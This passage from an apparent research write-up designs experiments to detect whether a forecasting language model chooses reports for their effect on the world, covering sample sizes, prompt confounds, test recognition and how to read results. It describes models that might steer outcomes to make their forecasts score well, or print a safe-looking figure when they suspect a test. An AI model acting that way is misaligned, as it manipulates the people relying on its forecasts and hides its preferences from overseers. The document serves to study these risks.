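n = 7.85 × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / (a − b)²

trials, where a and b are the proportions of high reports under A and B. The numbers are largest when the proportions are close to one half:

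| High reports under A | High reports under B | Trials per wiring |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 21 |
| 60% | 40% | 95 |
| 55% | 45% | 389 |
| 52.5% | 47.5% | 1,566 |

Comparing the selection difference for published reports with the one for sealed reports adds noise. If sealed reports vary as much as published ones, detecting a 20-point gap between the two differences takes about 189 trials in each of the four cells instead of 95. In practice, sealed reports should cluster near 0.5, so fewer trials will be enough.

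These figures assume independent trials. A thousand answers from one retrained model are evidence about that model only, so in the retraining arm each trial has to be a separate training run, and detecting small differences takes many runs. With a language model, answers to the same wording also tend to resemble each other. If the experimenter uses each wording 20 times and the correlation between its answers is 0.2, the required number of answers grows by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, from 389 to nearly 1,900. Using every wording under both wirings avoids much of this increase, because a wording that tends to produce high figures then raises them on both sides of the comparison.

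### Other reasons for a report to move

Instructions are the most obvious confound for a language model. The models in the price experiment were told to maximize their earnings, and a model given a similar instruction might switch to 0.9 because of it. The model would still be adapting to consequences, but its goal would come from the prompt rather than from training. The experimenter can distinguish these sources by using three prompts: one that asks only for accurate forecasts, one that also mentions the score, and one that tells the model to maximize the score. A switch under the first prompt is the best evidence that the preference came from training.

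Models also learn from stories and essays about clever forecasters, and may imitate them. A model trained on text about the Predict-O-Matic might act like a machine that makes the world predictable. If the imitation responds correctly to unfamiliar wirings, it passes the causal test as well as any other adaptation would, much as Bunthut's self-describing machine does. To test whether the behaviour needs a cue, the experimenter can replace the bank and the newspaper with an abstract task about coloured counters, which removes most of the cues, and see whether the difference remains.

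This change also solves another problem. A model may print 0.1 under both wirings because it learned from its training text that bank runs are bad, even if it also tends to choose forecasts that raise its score. It would have no similar reason to favour a red counter over a blue one.

Asking the model why it chose a figure is a poor substitute for these comparisons. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models' answers to abstract questions about themselves barely predicted their measured behaviour, with a mean score of 0.04. The average behaviour of other models predicted it far better, with a score of 0.53.

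Smaller details of the prompt can also matter. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) found that models forecast less accurately when the prompt presented the task as a story, even with the same news articles. The prompts for both wirings therefore need the same format and length. Invented events are safer than real ones because a model may repeat a forecast it has seen for a real event. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that models can copy the probabilities on prediction markets.

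A harder problem is that the model may recognize the test. If it suspects an experiment on manipulation, it might print the calm figure to look safe. If it takes the prompt for a logic puzzle, it might look for the clever answer and switch. Recognition can therefore hide a preference or create the appearance of one. It would help to mix the trials with ordinary forecasting questions and to compare prompts that look more and less like tests, but neither step can show that a model would behave the same way at a real newspaper.

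Finally, the forecaster may not know what would happen if it printed a different figure. The experimenter can check this by asking it how likely a run and the light would each be after it printed 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, with a separate session for each figure so that the questions don't suggest a comparison. If it answers correctly and still prints 0.1 under both wirings, it had the information it needed to switch.

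### Reading the results

For a language model with the wiring in its prompt, the likely patterns are these:

| Told to minimize loss | Neutral prompt, published report | Neutral prompt, sealed report | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| switches | switches | stays the same | It chooses the report for its effect on the light |
| switches | stays the same | stays the same | It could choose by loss but doesn't, as far as the test can detect |
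| switches | switches | switches | It reacts to the description of the wiring |
| stays the same | stays the same | stays the same | It can't work out or use the consequences |

A positive result in the first row would show steering in the sense that matters here. It wouldn't show that bank runs were the model's goal, since a run is only a side effect of making the light predictable. To show a stable aim that extends to other tasks, the experimenter would also need to find the same preference with different events and with no mention of a score.

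A positive result in the retraining arm applies to the training process and the model together. To test whether the trained model also adapts on its own, an experimenter could move a copy trained under wiring A to wiring B without training it further.

This arm is also the right one for testing language models that developers train by reinforcement on the outcomes of real questions. Training might have rewarded such a model for influencing outcomes if people read its answers while the questions were still open, but not if the questions had closed before it answered, since its answers then couldn't have affected the results.

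A null result limits how large the preference could be. If each wiring has 389 independent trials and the same proportion of high reports, close to one half, the 95% confidence interval for the selection difference runs from about −7 to +7 percentage points. With 95 trials per wiring, it runs from about −14 to +14. Even a very narrow interval applies only when one light is at stake, and a preference might still appear with more lights.

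A null result doesn't rule out other goals, since the program that protects the bank prints 0.1 under both wirings. To test for that goal, the experimenter would tell the model about the policy of rescuing only banks that have suffered runs. The formula that simulates the depositors doesn't take the policy as an input, so the accurate figures wouldn't change. A move from 0.1 to 0.9 would therefore mean that the model had been printing 0.1 to keep the bank open.
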